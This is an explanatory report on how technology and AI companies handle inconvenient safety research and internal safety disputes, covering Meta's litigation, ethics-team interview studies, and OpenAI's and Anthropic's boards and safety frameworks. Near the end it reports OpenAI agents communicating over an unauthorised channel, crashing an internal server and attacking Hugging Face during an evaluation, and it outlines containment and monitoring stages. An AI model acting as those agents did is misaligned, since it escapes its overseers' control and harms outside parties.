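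Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, quotes a Meta employee's message that began, "If the results are bad and we don't publish and they leak". The employee feared that Meta would then look like the tobacco companies that had kept quiet about the harm cigarettes did.

The research did become evidence when four states' case against Meta went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in August 2026. In the trial's second week, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general of states, territories and the District of Columbia. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to limit teenagers' use of its apps, but admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). About $5 billion of that depends on rivals accepting similar terms. The judge approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B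 Deal Over Social Media Harms*), so the jury never decided whether Meta had hidden what it knew.

Meta lost a judgment of nearly $1 billion in New Mexico that August. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, says that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts remain open. The Project Mercury allegations are part of the school districts' case. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta is also appealing against a Los Angeles jury's verdict, for only $6 million, against it and Google in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child.

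Under the settlement, an independent auditor can examine Meta's raw data and internal documents to check whether the company keeps its promises. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The deal also sets up a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, according to Scientific American.

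### Why silence can pay

In theory, customers and investors could infer bad results from a company's silence. Suppose everyone knows that each company has tested its product and given it a score from 0 (very harmful) to 100 (harmless), with every score equally likely. If customers and investors assume that a silent company scored 50, the average, every company that scored higher will publish. The silent companies then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until every company has a reason to publish except one that scored 0.

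In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that this breaks down when outsiders don't know whether a company has a result. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that it does. Out of 100 companies, 25 have no result, and their products average 50. Of the other 75, the 25 that scored below 33 keep quiet, and their products average about 17. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so they value all 50 silent companies at the overall average, 33. A company that scored 20 therefore gains 13 points by saying nothing, while one that scored 40 gains 7 by publishing.

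More generally, if the company has a result with probability q, it hides any score below 100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Chance that the company has a result | Scores it hides |
|---|---|
| 36% | Below 44 |
| 75% | Below 33 |
| 96% | Below 17 |
| 100% | None |

A company can hide findings more easily when outsiders know little about what its staff are studying. Silence from a well-known research team looks more suspicious, because people assume the team must have found something. The public learned of one research project, code-named Project Mercury, from a lawsuit five years later.

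Dye's model assumes that companies can't lie about their results and that outsiders draw the right conclusions from silence. Real customers may not notice the silence, in which case hiding results benefits the company even more. The model also assumes that hidden results stay hidden. If they could come out later, a company might prefer not to do the research.

### Why a company might not look

In Dye's model, companies get their information by chance. If a company could choose whether to run a study and were sure of keeping a bad result secret, it would often want to run one, since it could still advertise a good result.

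Now suppose that a hidden result can come out. A study costs $1 million and has a 70 per cent chance of finding no harm, which would be worth $20 million in goodwill. If it finds harm, publishing would cost the company $150 million in lost business. Hiding the result would cost $400 million if lawyers obtained it and nothing otherwise. There is a 25 per cent chance that they would, so the expected cost of hiding is $100 million. That is less than the cost of publishing, so the company would hide a bad result.

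Before the study, the company expects to gain $14 million from good news (70 per cent of $20 million) and lose $30 million from bad news (30 per cent of $100 million). After paying for the study, it would be $17 million worse off on average, so it does better not to run it. If the chance of exposure were below about 11 per cent, it would run the study and withhold any bad result.

Punishing companies more harshly for hiding results doesn't solve this. If exposure cost $800 million, the expected cost of hiding a bad result would rise to $200 million, and the company would publish it instead. But the company would then expect to lose $32 million by running the study, so it would have even less reason to start. The example leaves out the chance to fix the product, which could make a study worthwhile for a company that would otherwise have to pay for much of the harm.

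Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, described something similar at the Oakland trial, saying that Instagram took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to users under 13 (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*). American law forbids companies from collecting such children's data without their parents' consent, but for services aimed at a general audience it applies only when the company actually knows a user's age. A company can therefore avoid this requirement by not asking. Béjar was giving his impression of the company's attitude, and Meta, which bans children under 13, rejected the states' claims.

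According to EPIC, the states' case relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages. An AI company could conclude from this that it should publish its findings early and fix its products, or that it should stop commissioning research that might be used against it in court.

### Which subjects do companies study less?

If companies avoid awkward subjects, their published work should show gaps. Strauss and colleagues looked for such gaps in 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. They searched a public research database for terms such as "language model" and added papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They used one of OpenAI's models to pick out the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. To count papers on particular risks, they searched all the titles and abstracts for keywords and credited each institution according to its share of a paper's authors. On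 that basis, the universities had 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Hallucination and other errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |

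Companies published proportionally much less than universities on misinformation and medicine, and Strauss and colleagues found that they also had far less influence in research on bias. But relative to their output, companies wrote about errors twice as often as universities. This fits the commercial explanation quite well, since customers will pay for a more accurate model. Universities also have medical and business schools, though, which could explain some of the gap in medicine and finance. Safety and reliability also made up a larger share of the companies' work, 16 per cent compared with 12 per cent at universities.

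The figures for persuasion and sycophancy are almost equal, which counts against simple suppression, though six papers are too few to prove much. The keywords could also miss relevant work, such as a paper on loneliness among chatbot users whose title and abstract don't include a word like "addictive" or "persuasive".

Counting published papers can't show why one is missing. The company may never have studied the subject, or it may have blocked the paper or used the results privately to improve its product. It may also have published the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Strauss and colleagues, who left out system cards, found that Google DeepMind's output fell especially steeply between 2023 and 2024. They suggest both deliberate secrecy and the laboratory's move into product work as explanations. To separate the two, they would need to know how many papers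 staff had submitted for internal approval and what happened to each.

### Secrecy or suppression?

Companies have good reasons to hold some work back. A new training method may have been expensive to develop, and rivals could copy it from a paper within weeks. Explaining how to get past a model's safeguards could help criminals. Some papers are wrong, and a famous company's name can mislead people into trusting a weak study.

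Carlini accepts the first reason. He says Anthropic doesn't publish how it trains models or builds products, but does publish safety research because it doesn't think safety should be a competitive advantage. He discussed this with staff at every level before joining, though he admits he may have received special treatment. The distinction is useful but hard to apply to a method that makes a model both safer and more capable.

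Outsiders can judge a company's reason for withholding research by checking whether it applies to the finding itself or only to the details. A company can usually report that a product harms people without revealing how it trained the model. If publication would help attackers, the company can warn those at risk, fix the fault and publish later. DeepMind's six-month embargo is consistent with protecting trade secrets, because it ends once the secret has lost some of its value. Tougher review of papers that expose weaknesses in products is harder to justify on these grounds, unless attackers could exploit the weakness.

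A company's claim that a paper was too weak to publish is harder to judge, because outsiders rarely see the paper. One test is whether the company is as strict with flattering results. If its reviewers reject 30 per cent of the papers that make its products look good and 60 per cent of those that make them look bad, the critical papers may be worse, but the company should be able to show its reasons. Independent reviewers could read a sample of the papers without knowing what the company had decided.

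*Stochastic Parrots* was mostly a review of published work, so neither trade secrets nor misuse could explain Google's order to withdraw it. The only remaining explanation was its quality, but the conference's reviewers thought it good enough to publish. In the case of Project Mercury, Meta found fault with the method. A company that wanted the answer would normally then design a better experiment, but the school districts' lawyers allege that Meta stopped studying the question.

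## How do ethics and safety staff get product teams to change anything?

Staff who find a fault in a product usually care more about getting it fixed than about publishing a paper on it. The product team normally has to make the fix, and it has a launch date to meet. Since 2019, academics have interviewed ethics and safety staff about how they deal with this. Most interviews took place before AI products reached anything like their present scale, and many interviewees worked at general technology companies, such as social networks and sellers of business software, rather than at laboratories like OpenAI. Their accounts are still the most detailed evidence of what happens between finding a fault and changing the product.

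### Volunteers with no mandate

Volunteers did much of the work on responsible AI in 2019. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in late 2019, at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. Eleven did responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 did it without a team. Some didn't know how to present this work in a performance review, because employers mostly judged people by the revenue they brought in.

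Most organisations acted only when the press or a regulator forced them to. Staff learned to use this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. One person took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. Whether anyone listened depended largely on seniority and personal contacts.

A few organisations had made the work easier by reviewing systems before launch, paying people to do it and letting staff take disputes to senior managers. But rigid incentives could still get in the way. Some companies, for example, rewarded complicated technical solutions even when a problem didn't need them.

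Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to veto a system without being overruled. This would end the dependence on personal contacts. But if ten people each had a veto, and each wrongly objected to 5 per cent of good products, together they would stop about 40 per cent of good products, assuming they judged independently. The participants had come because they cared about responsible AI, so they may not have worried much about false alarms.

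The interviews have limits too. Rakova and colleagues found some interviewees through others and recorded only 11 of the conversations. Their sample included staff in marketing and human resources, so it covers companies that use AI as well as those that make it.

### Persuasion without authority

By 2022 more companies had hired specialists, but the specialists still had to ask for favours. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former AI ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and conferences. The researchers call these staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for each change themselves, one colleague at a time.

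Product teams were mostly friendly, but they often agreed that a problem mattered and then said they had no time to deal with it before launch. They also wanted numbers. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful product alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He didn't think he saw any while he was there. He also had three bosses in three months. Reorganisations particularly damage ethics work because so much of it depends on knowing the right people.

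When persuasion fails, the person who raised the problem may suffer for it. An interviewee whom Ali and colleagues call Dave started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to be the one telling teams to pull a product just before launch, with nothing to protect him. Staff from marginalised groups often felt more obliged to speak up, and many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru's exit from Google as a warning of what could happen to those who did.

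A director who worked outside AI ethics explained the product side's view. He had never consulted his company's fairness team, and he made the reasonable point that small teams couldn't keep auditing every product. He also said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of it for racial bias in its algorithms.

Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is small, but it suggests that interviews with ethics staff may understate the problem, since these staff mostly describe the product teams they reached.

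It is hard to tell which way the sample is biased. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People with the worst experiences may have been the least free to talk, and satisfied staff may have seen no reason to take part.

### One request, step by step

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. All worked in the United States, half for social media companies and half for companies that sell to other businesses. Some of these companies had formal release reviews, required documents and shared testing tools. The interviewees could explain at length how they found and measured problems, but often admitted that they knew little about what product teams had decided as a result.

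This invented but typical example shows how a finding can get lost. A company is four weeks from launching a tool that summarises job applications in its recruitment software. Maya, who works on AI ethics, suspects that the tool leaves out more achievements when English is the applicant's second language. A proper fix would need new training data and delay the launch by six weeks.

Maya knows about the tool only because an engineer mentioned it over lunch. The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed also relied heavily on informal contacts to learn what product teams were planning, and some teams kept their release dates secret.

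Next Maya needs to test it. One interviewee's product team hadn't given the ethics staff access to a version that behaved like the one customers would use, so the staff had to write their own scripts to collect its output. Maya does the same, which takes a week. The product team has therefore helped make her results late, and late results are the most disruptive to act on.

Maya finds that the tool leaves out 30 per cent of achievements for second-language applicants and 20 per cent for everyone else. An engineer asks what gap would be acceptable. Engineers similarly asked one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees whether the target was 80 or 85 per cent, and there was often no agreed answer. Maya also avoids calling the tool unfair, and says instead that it is inaccurate and that customers will miss good candidates. Another interviewee said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics"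 with product teams, and offered to help them make a better product instead.

The product manager accepts the finding but won't move the launch. His team writes its own fix, an instruction telling the model to treat all applicants equally, without asking Maya whether it will work. Ahlawat and colleagues heard of several product teams that settled ethical questions on their own. Some resented outsiders telling them what was right on their platform, and believed they knew their own systems best. They often did, but a team can know how its system works without knowing how it treats people it hasn't been tested on. Ethics staff sometimes had to redo these fixes. At one company, a list of blocked words added before public demonstrations broke other systems.

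In one dispute, an ethics team wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests. The product team saw answering them as a selling point and refused to limit it at all. It accepted stricter rules in other parts of the system instead, so the ethics team got a concession of the product team's choosing.

Maya can still appeal to someone senior, but a former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president was willing to get in the way of another team's launch. A company lawyer would be more useful, because the launch will probably wait if the lawyer says the tool may break employment law. Without that warning, the product manager promises new training data in a later release. Three months later a reorganisation moves him to another team, and his successor doesn't know about the promise.

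A formal release review would help Maya, but it might not give her the final say. One scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, yet before an important launch its ethics team was told that it had three months and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, ethics staff may have some real authority but almost no formal authority.

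Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees thought this was right and saw their job as supplying good analysis. One was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still believed that product managers should decide, because a product also has to be useful and affordable. In Maya's case, the tool might be fairer than the tired recruiters it replaces. If so, a delay would hurt some of the people she wants to protect. A product manager is well placed to weigh this, but he also has a strong reason to favour the launch, since his own success depends on it.

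### The arguments that work

Half of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees described taking guidance from legal and policy staff or choosing their work according to regulatory risk. Regulation is persuasive because it turns a speculative harm into a definite consequence, such as a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. A law can help before it comes into force, since a company may have to prepare for it. One interviewee said that a lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any disagreement from executives.

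The other argument that regularly worked was product quality. Product teams don't want a chatbot that invents facts or insults customers. Some ethics staff used this argument tactically, to avoid debating values, while others sincerely believed that an ethical product was one that worked well for everybody. At social media companies, some looked for fairer designs that would also keep people on the platform. The argument fails when users like what harms them, as with the flattering version of ChatGPT.

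Ethics teams also temporarily got more control over products during elections or after bad press, and some turned an emergency fix into a lasting project.

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics". The phrase plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that is worth releasing. Ethics staff can get a change if a regulator might demand it, if many customers would notice it, or if the company is already in trouble. The same fault in Maya's tool could therefore lead to very different outcomes:

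| Situation | Maya's best argument | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The fault affects 40% of applicants | Product quality | A fix before launch or soon after |
| It affects 2%, and the law clearly forbids it | Regulation | The launch waits |
| It affects 2%, no law applies, but a newspaper has found it | Crisis | A quick fix, and more influence for Maya for a while |
| It affects 2%, with no law and no publicity | None that works reliably | The fix slips from one quarter to the next |

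The last row includes harm to small groups and efforts to explain a system's decisions or give users more control over it. One team had worked on explanations before its company moved it to legal compliance, and a member felt that it now served the business rather than the people who used the products. Questions about what is good for society also fare badly. An engineer at a social media company wanted to promote better local civic content, but the product team resisted because there was too little of it to affect the team's main targets.

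These arguments can also lead to fixes that protect the company but harm other people. If a model sometimes insults a minority, the company's safest option may be to block every mention of that minority, which also removes the group from ordinary answers.

Minimum viable ethics has some merit. Neither product managers nor ethics staff have a special right to settle contested moral questions for millions of users. If legislators set the rules, voters can remove those legislators. But this defence works only if legislators have dealt with the question, and AI products often change faster than laws do.

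### Policy on paper

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described decoupling, in which organisations adopt formal structures to satisfy outsiders while their work goes on much as before. Ali and colleagues give the example of a head teacher who introduces a policy to improve teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie. Ahlawat and colleagues point out that when departments work separately and nobody keeps proper track of results, even the organisation's own staff may believe that the policy is working.

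Decoupling can be a gap between policy and practice, as when a company requires a fairness test that nobody runs, or a gap between means and ends, as when everybody runs the test but the products stay the same. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to the second kind, partly because its results are hard to measure. Ahlawat and colleagues found a likely example at a company whose ethics team had built a fairness measure into its A/B testing system. A member of the team said that getting people to act on the measure was a separate problem.

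To an ethics team, decoupling can look just like losing a fair argument. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest recording how often managers approve updates that fail a fairness test, which would help distinguish the two. Suppose the test flags 50 updates in a year. If managers approve 49 of them unchanged, either the test is mostly for show or it raises far too many false alarms, and checking what later happened to users could show which. If they change 20, the test has real influence. The interview studies had no such records, so their evidence of decoupling rests mainly on what staff remembered and chose to tell.

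Regulation doesn't necessarily change the product. When a law is vague, companies' own lawyers and compliance staff are the first to decide what it requires. Ahlawat and colleagues draw on research by the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that courts can come to accept a company's procedures as proof that it has complied with privacy law. It is easy to check that a website has a privacy policy, but the policy reveals little about what the company does with people's data. Maya's strongest argument could therefore lead to a new form for product managers to fill in, with no change to the tool.

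### Has anything changed since 2023?

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025, and found that companies had become much more organised. Since 2023, more studies have described specialist jobs, routine fairness tests and oversight committees, and some staff now have performance targets for documentation. Vaast interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry was taking AI ethics more seriously. Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers, including recent ones, report that companies often give responsible AI work less priority than other AI development. Companies seem to be putting more of their policies into practice, but those practices still fall short of their goals.

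The 120 papers provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Most of the reviewed studies relied on interviews, and people in almost any job will mention a lack of time and money if asked about obstacles. Only two of the 161 studies included controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, though that makes an unflattering finding about technology companies somewhat more believable.

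Deng and colleagues also found a problem on the ethics side. More than 120 papers report that even people responsible for ethics work often lacked the training to do it well. Some ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding the measures, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. A product manager would be right to ignore such advice, and giving the people who offer it a veto would make things worse.

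Ethics and safety staff can also point to customer demand. In some of the reviewed studies, work on explaining AI decisions got more support once customers asked for it. This could help Maya if the employers who buy her company's software want proof that it treats applicants fairly. The applicants aren't customers, so they have less influence.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems for harmful behaviour or did closely related work. Eleven said that testing began only after developers had built the software. On the fifth day of one test, a tester's boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. An engineer at an online shopping company said his company didn't want to be the least compliant on AI safety, so it would "aim to be the second least". Other companies have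 little reason to improve if officials enforce a rule only against the worst offender. The findings may not apply in other countries. Only six interviewees were employed by technology companies, and more than half of the 17 had been testing for less than a year.

There is much less systematic evidence from the leading developers. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a government-commissioned report that found significant safety concerns among workers at these companies. But a survey of concerns can't show what happens when someone asks a product team for a change.

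Safety staff at these companies may have some advantages over Maya. A laboratory launches only a few major models a year, so safety staff don't have to find out about a launch by chance. Safety frameworks also set thresholds for some dangers, so staff can answer engineers who ask what result is acceptable. But it may be no clearer who has authority. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), it is uncertain which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executives.

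The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for employee protections, has designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University that could fill part of this gap. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can answer questions about what stops people from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results. The survey may reveal common obstacles, but it may not show which company handles them best, because respondents don't have to name their employer and AIWI says it won't compare companies. People with a grievance may also be the most likely to respond.

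## Can boards, trusts and written safety rules settle the disputes?

A safety team that loses an argument with a product team can appeal to senior managers, but those managers often want to launch the product too. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore put their managers under directors or trustees who have a duty to a public mission. Both companies have also written safety rules that are meant to bind even the chief executive.

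### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

Until 2025, a nonprofit board fully controlled OpenAI's business. Most of its directors had no financial stake in the company, and their main duty was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines at least as smart as people, would be safe. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, notes that the board could declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI, which would end the right of partners such as Microsoft to use its technology.

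In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman. On the 17th the other four, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had lost their board seats.

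Nobody seriously questioned the board's right to dismiss Sam Altman. But OpenAI's value lay mostly in its staff and the computing power that Microsoft supplied, and both could go elsewhere. The directors could have kept control of the company but lost nearly all its staff.

Many of the staff also stood to lose money. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, gave a different reason in court in 2026, saying she had understood that Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating. Employees could have signed the letter for either reason, so the number of signatures can't show which motive was stronger.

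The episode is also a poor test of whether a board can enforce safety. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. If the directors had named a dangerous launch that Altman had hidden from them, some staff might have taken their side.

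### What the directors didn't know

Toner gave examples in a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures.

One of those procedures was a review by the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft whose approval either company needed to deploy the most capable models. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman, that he told OpenAI's directors the committee had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the committee had approved only one.

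Microsoft also tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the committee's approval. According to Hagey, OpenAI's directors heard about this from an employee, not from Altman. When the New York Times reported the tests in 2024, Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in them, then confirmed running small tests with an early version that the committee hadn't reviewed beforehand. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who made the story public, said the committee did nothing to stop the wider launch once it found out.

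A third case came up at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, said no board could accept such conduct, but he was assuming that the lawyer's facts were right.

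The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Those claims were about whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's founding purpose for money, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about GPT-4 Turbo. McCauley and Toner lost their board seats in a fight with Altman and have a strong reason to justify starting it. Still, Microsoft's admission supports their broader point that a launch could get past the safety committee without the chief executive telling OpenAI's directors.

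### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In September 2024, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into a board oversight body that could delay launches, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Altman had sat on the original committee. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the current one.

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of its shares. The Foundation still appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. Not For Private Gain lists 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in return for letting the restructuring go ahead. The most important is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety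 and security. The safety committee is part of the Foundation's board and can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release.

The arrangement is weak because almost the same people sit on both boards. Kolter was the only Foundation director who wasn't also a director of the corporation. OpenAI had a year to name a second but had not done so by September 2026. It had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that OpenAI's website presents as a customer. There was also no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain thinks the restructuring was a major loss for the public, so it looks for faults, but OpenAI could easily correct these facts if they were wrong.

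Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial is the best evidence that the committee matters. He said it had formally asked for two delays and had often requested more data before a final review, which also held models back. He said that nobody had resisted. That could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much. Knowing what was delayed and for how long would help show which is true, but OpenAI hasn't published those details.

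Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the failures that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel on 12 May 2026. A team noticed the activity that month but didn't understand what it meant. On 27 June the staff handling suspicious activity traced it to an evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation.

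Aghion and Tirole's model shows why access matters. The committee has the formal authority, and the executives are its advisers. Suppose the committee finds out for itself 10 per cent of the time what is going on, while the executives know 90 per cent of the time. The executives then settle 81 per cent of decisions, even though the committee could overrule them on every one. If a few full-time investigators raised the committee's figure to 50 per cent, the executives' share would fall to 45 per cent.

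OpenAI has never said publicly what counts as a "safety and security" decision, so the committee may have power over a model that can hack a bank but none over a growth target for ChatGPT.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic lets people outside the company choose some of its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, is a small group of trustees with backgrounds in fields such as security and global development. They own no shares in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors, and the number it could elect was to grow to a majority. Anthropic must also notify the trustees of certain actions that could significantly change the business.

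The Trust was slow to use its power. It chose its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024 and its second, Reed Hastings of Netflix, a year later. By April 2026 the directors it had chosen made up a majority of the board. Most had run large companies, which probably makes them good at supervising executives, but they aren't known for technical work on AI safety.

A director the Trust elects still has to weigh the mission against shareholders' interests. The trustees can't cancel a launch or give a safety team more chips. The chief executive can, and the trustees can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive. OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests how hard it would be to replace a chief executive if most of the staff objected.

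As first designed, the Trust also protected investors by letting a large enough majority of shareholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. Under a provision like this, it matters who owns the voting shares. Early investors and employees had chosen a company with an unusual structure, whereas many people who buy listed shares just want a good return. But a very large majority is harder to gather from thousands of scattered shareholders than from a few investors who know each other.

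Going public in 2026 had one clear legal effect on Anthropic, which was to lower the stake shareholders need to sue directors for failing to weigh the public purpose properly. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can bring such a case. In a private company they need at least 2 per cent of the shares, which would cost $2 billion for every $100 billion the company is worth. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. A small foundation could now afford to sue, but a safety team that doesn't own enough shares still can't. The foundation would probably lose, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal stake in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

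### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

DeepMind tried to get similar protection after it had sold itself. When Google bought it in 2014, the founders obtained a promise of an ethics board, but the public has learned very little about that board. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had proposed a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google had ended the talks that spring. A review body of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

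DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its owner wrote off a debt of £1.1 billion that year. Google could reasonably object to paying for a laboratory it wouldn't control. The founders could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but they would have lost access to Google's computers. Two years after the talks ended, Google merged DeepMind with its own AI group.

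### Who may overrule whom under OpenAI's rules

Written rules could help safety staff more than a distant board could, because the rules can apply to every launch. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies share several features, including plans to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the company has safeguards for them, and some form of oversight to check that staff follow the policy, though the details of who makes these decisions are easier to miss.

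Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, staff first run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can ask for a deeper investigation, and then judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It recommends what to do next, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. The same leaders appoint the group's chair and members, who serve one year at a time. Leaders can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says can't "filibuster". The board's safety committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

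Safety staff therefore have a right to produce evidence and a recommendation, but only the directors can stop a determined chief executive. The annual terms could also make members cautious, since a member who objects too often may not be reappointed. However, the framework requires a record of the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so an executive who ignores a warning knows that colleagues may read it.

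OpenAI also seems to have changed who prepares the evidence. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), separate leaders have handled biological, cyber and self-improvement risks since the disputed break-up of the preparedness team, and all of them report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. This puts the analysts closer to the engineers, but no single team is responsible for assessing all the risks together.

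In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. Under it, the company won't deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed an acceptable level. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the framework. They present important changes to the board's safety committee "for oversight", which is weaker than needing its approval, and publish them, with reasons, within 30 days.

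Not For Private Gain calls this second framework a watered-down version of the first. It says only that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, and it applies mostly to models that customers use, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models inside the company. But the weaker framework is legally enforceable. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, which is about 13 minutes of revenue for OpenAI, based on The Next Web's figure of more than $40 billion a year. The European Union can fine the providers of such models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or about $1.2 billion for OpenAI, which gives the company a much stronger reason to follow legal advice.

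### The rules of November 2026

The models involved in the break-in at Hugging Face hadn't been launched, which exposed a gap in rules that concentrated on launches. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that staff should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on the company's most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a written argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those engineers prepare for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", so its documents don't have to meet that standard yet.

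In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. A model has to pass a safety review before each move. The most detailed account outside the company, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains what each stage involves:

| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
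| Research | Sealed environments with no internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | Real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | The model's own good behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Release | Customers' tasks | The same, plus investigations of misuse afterwards |

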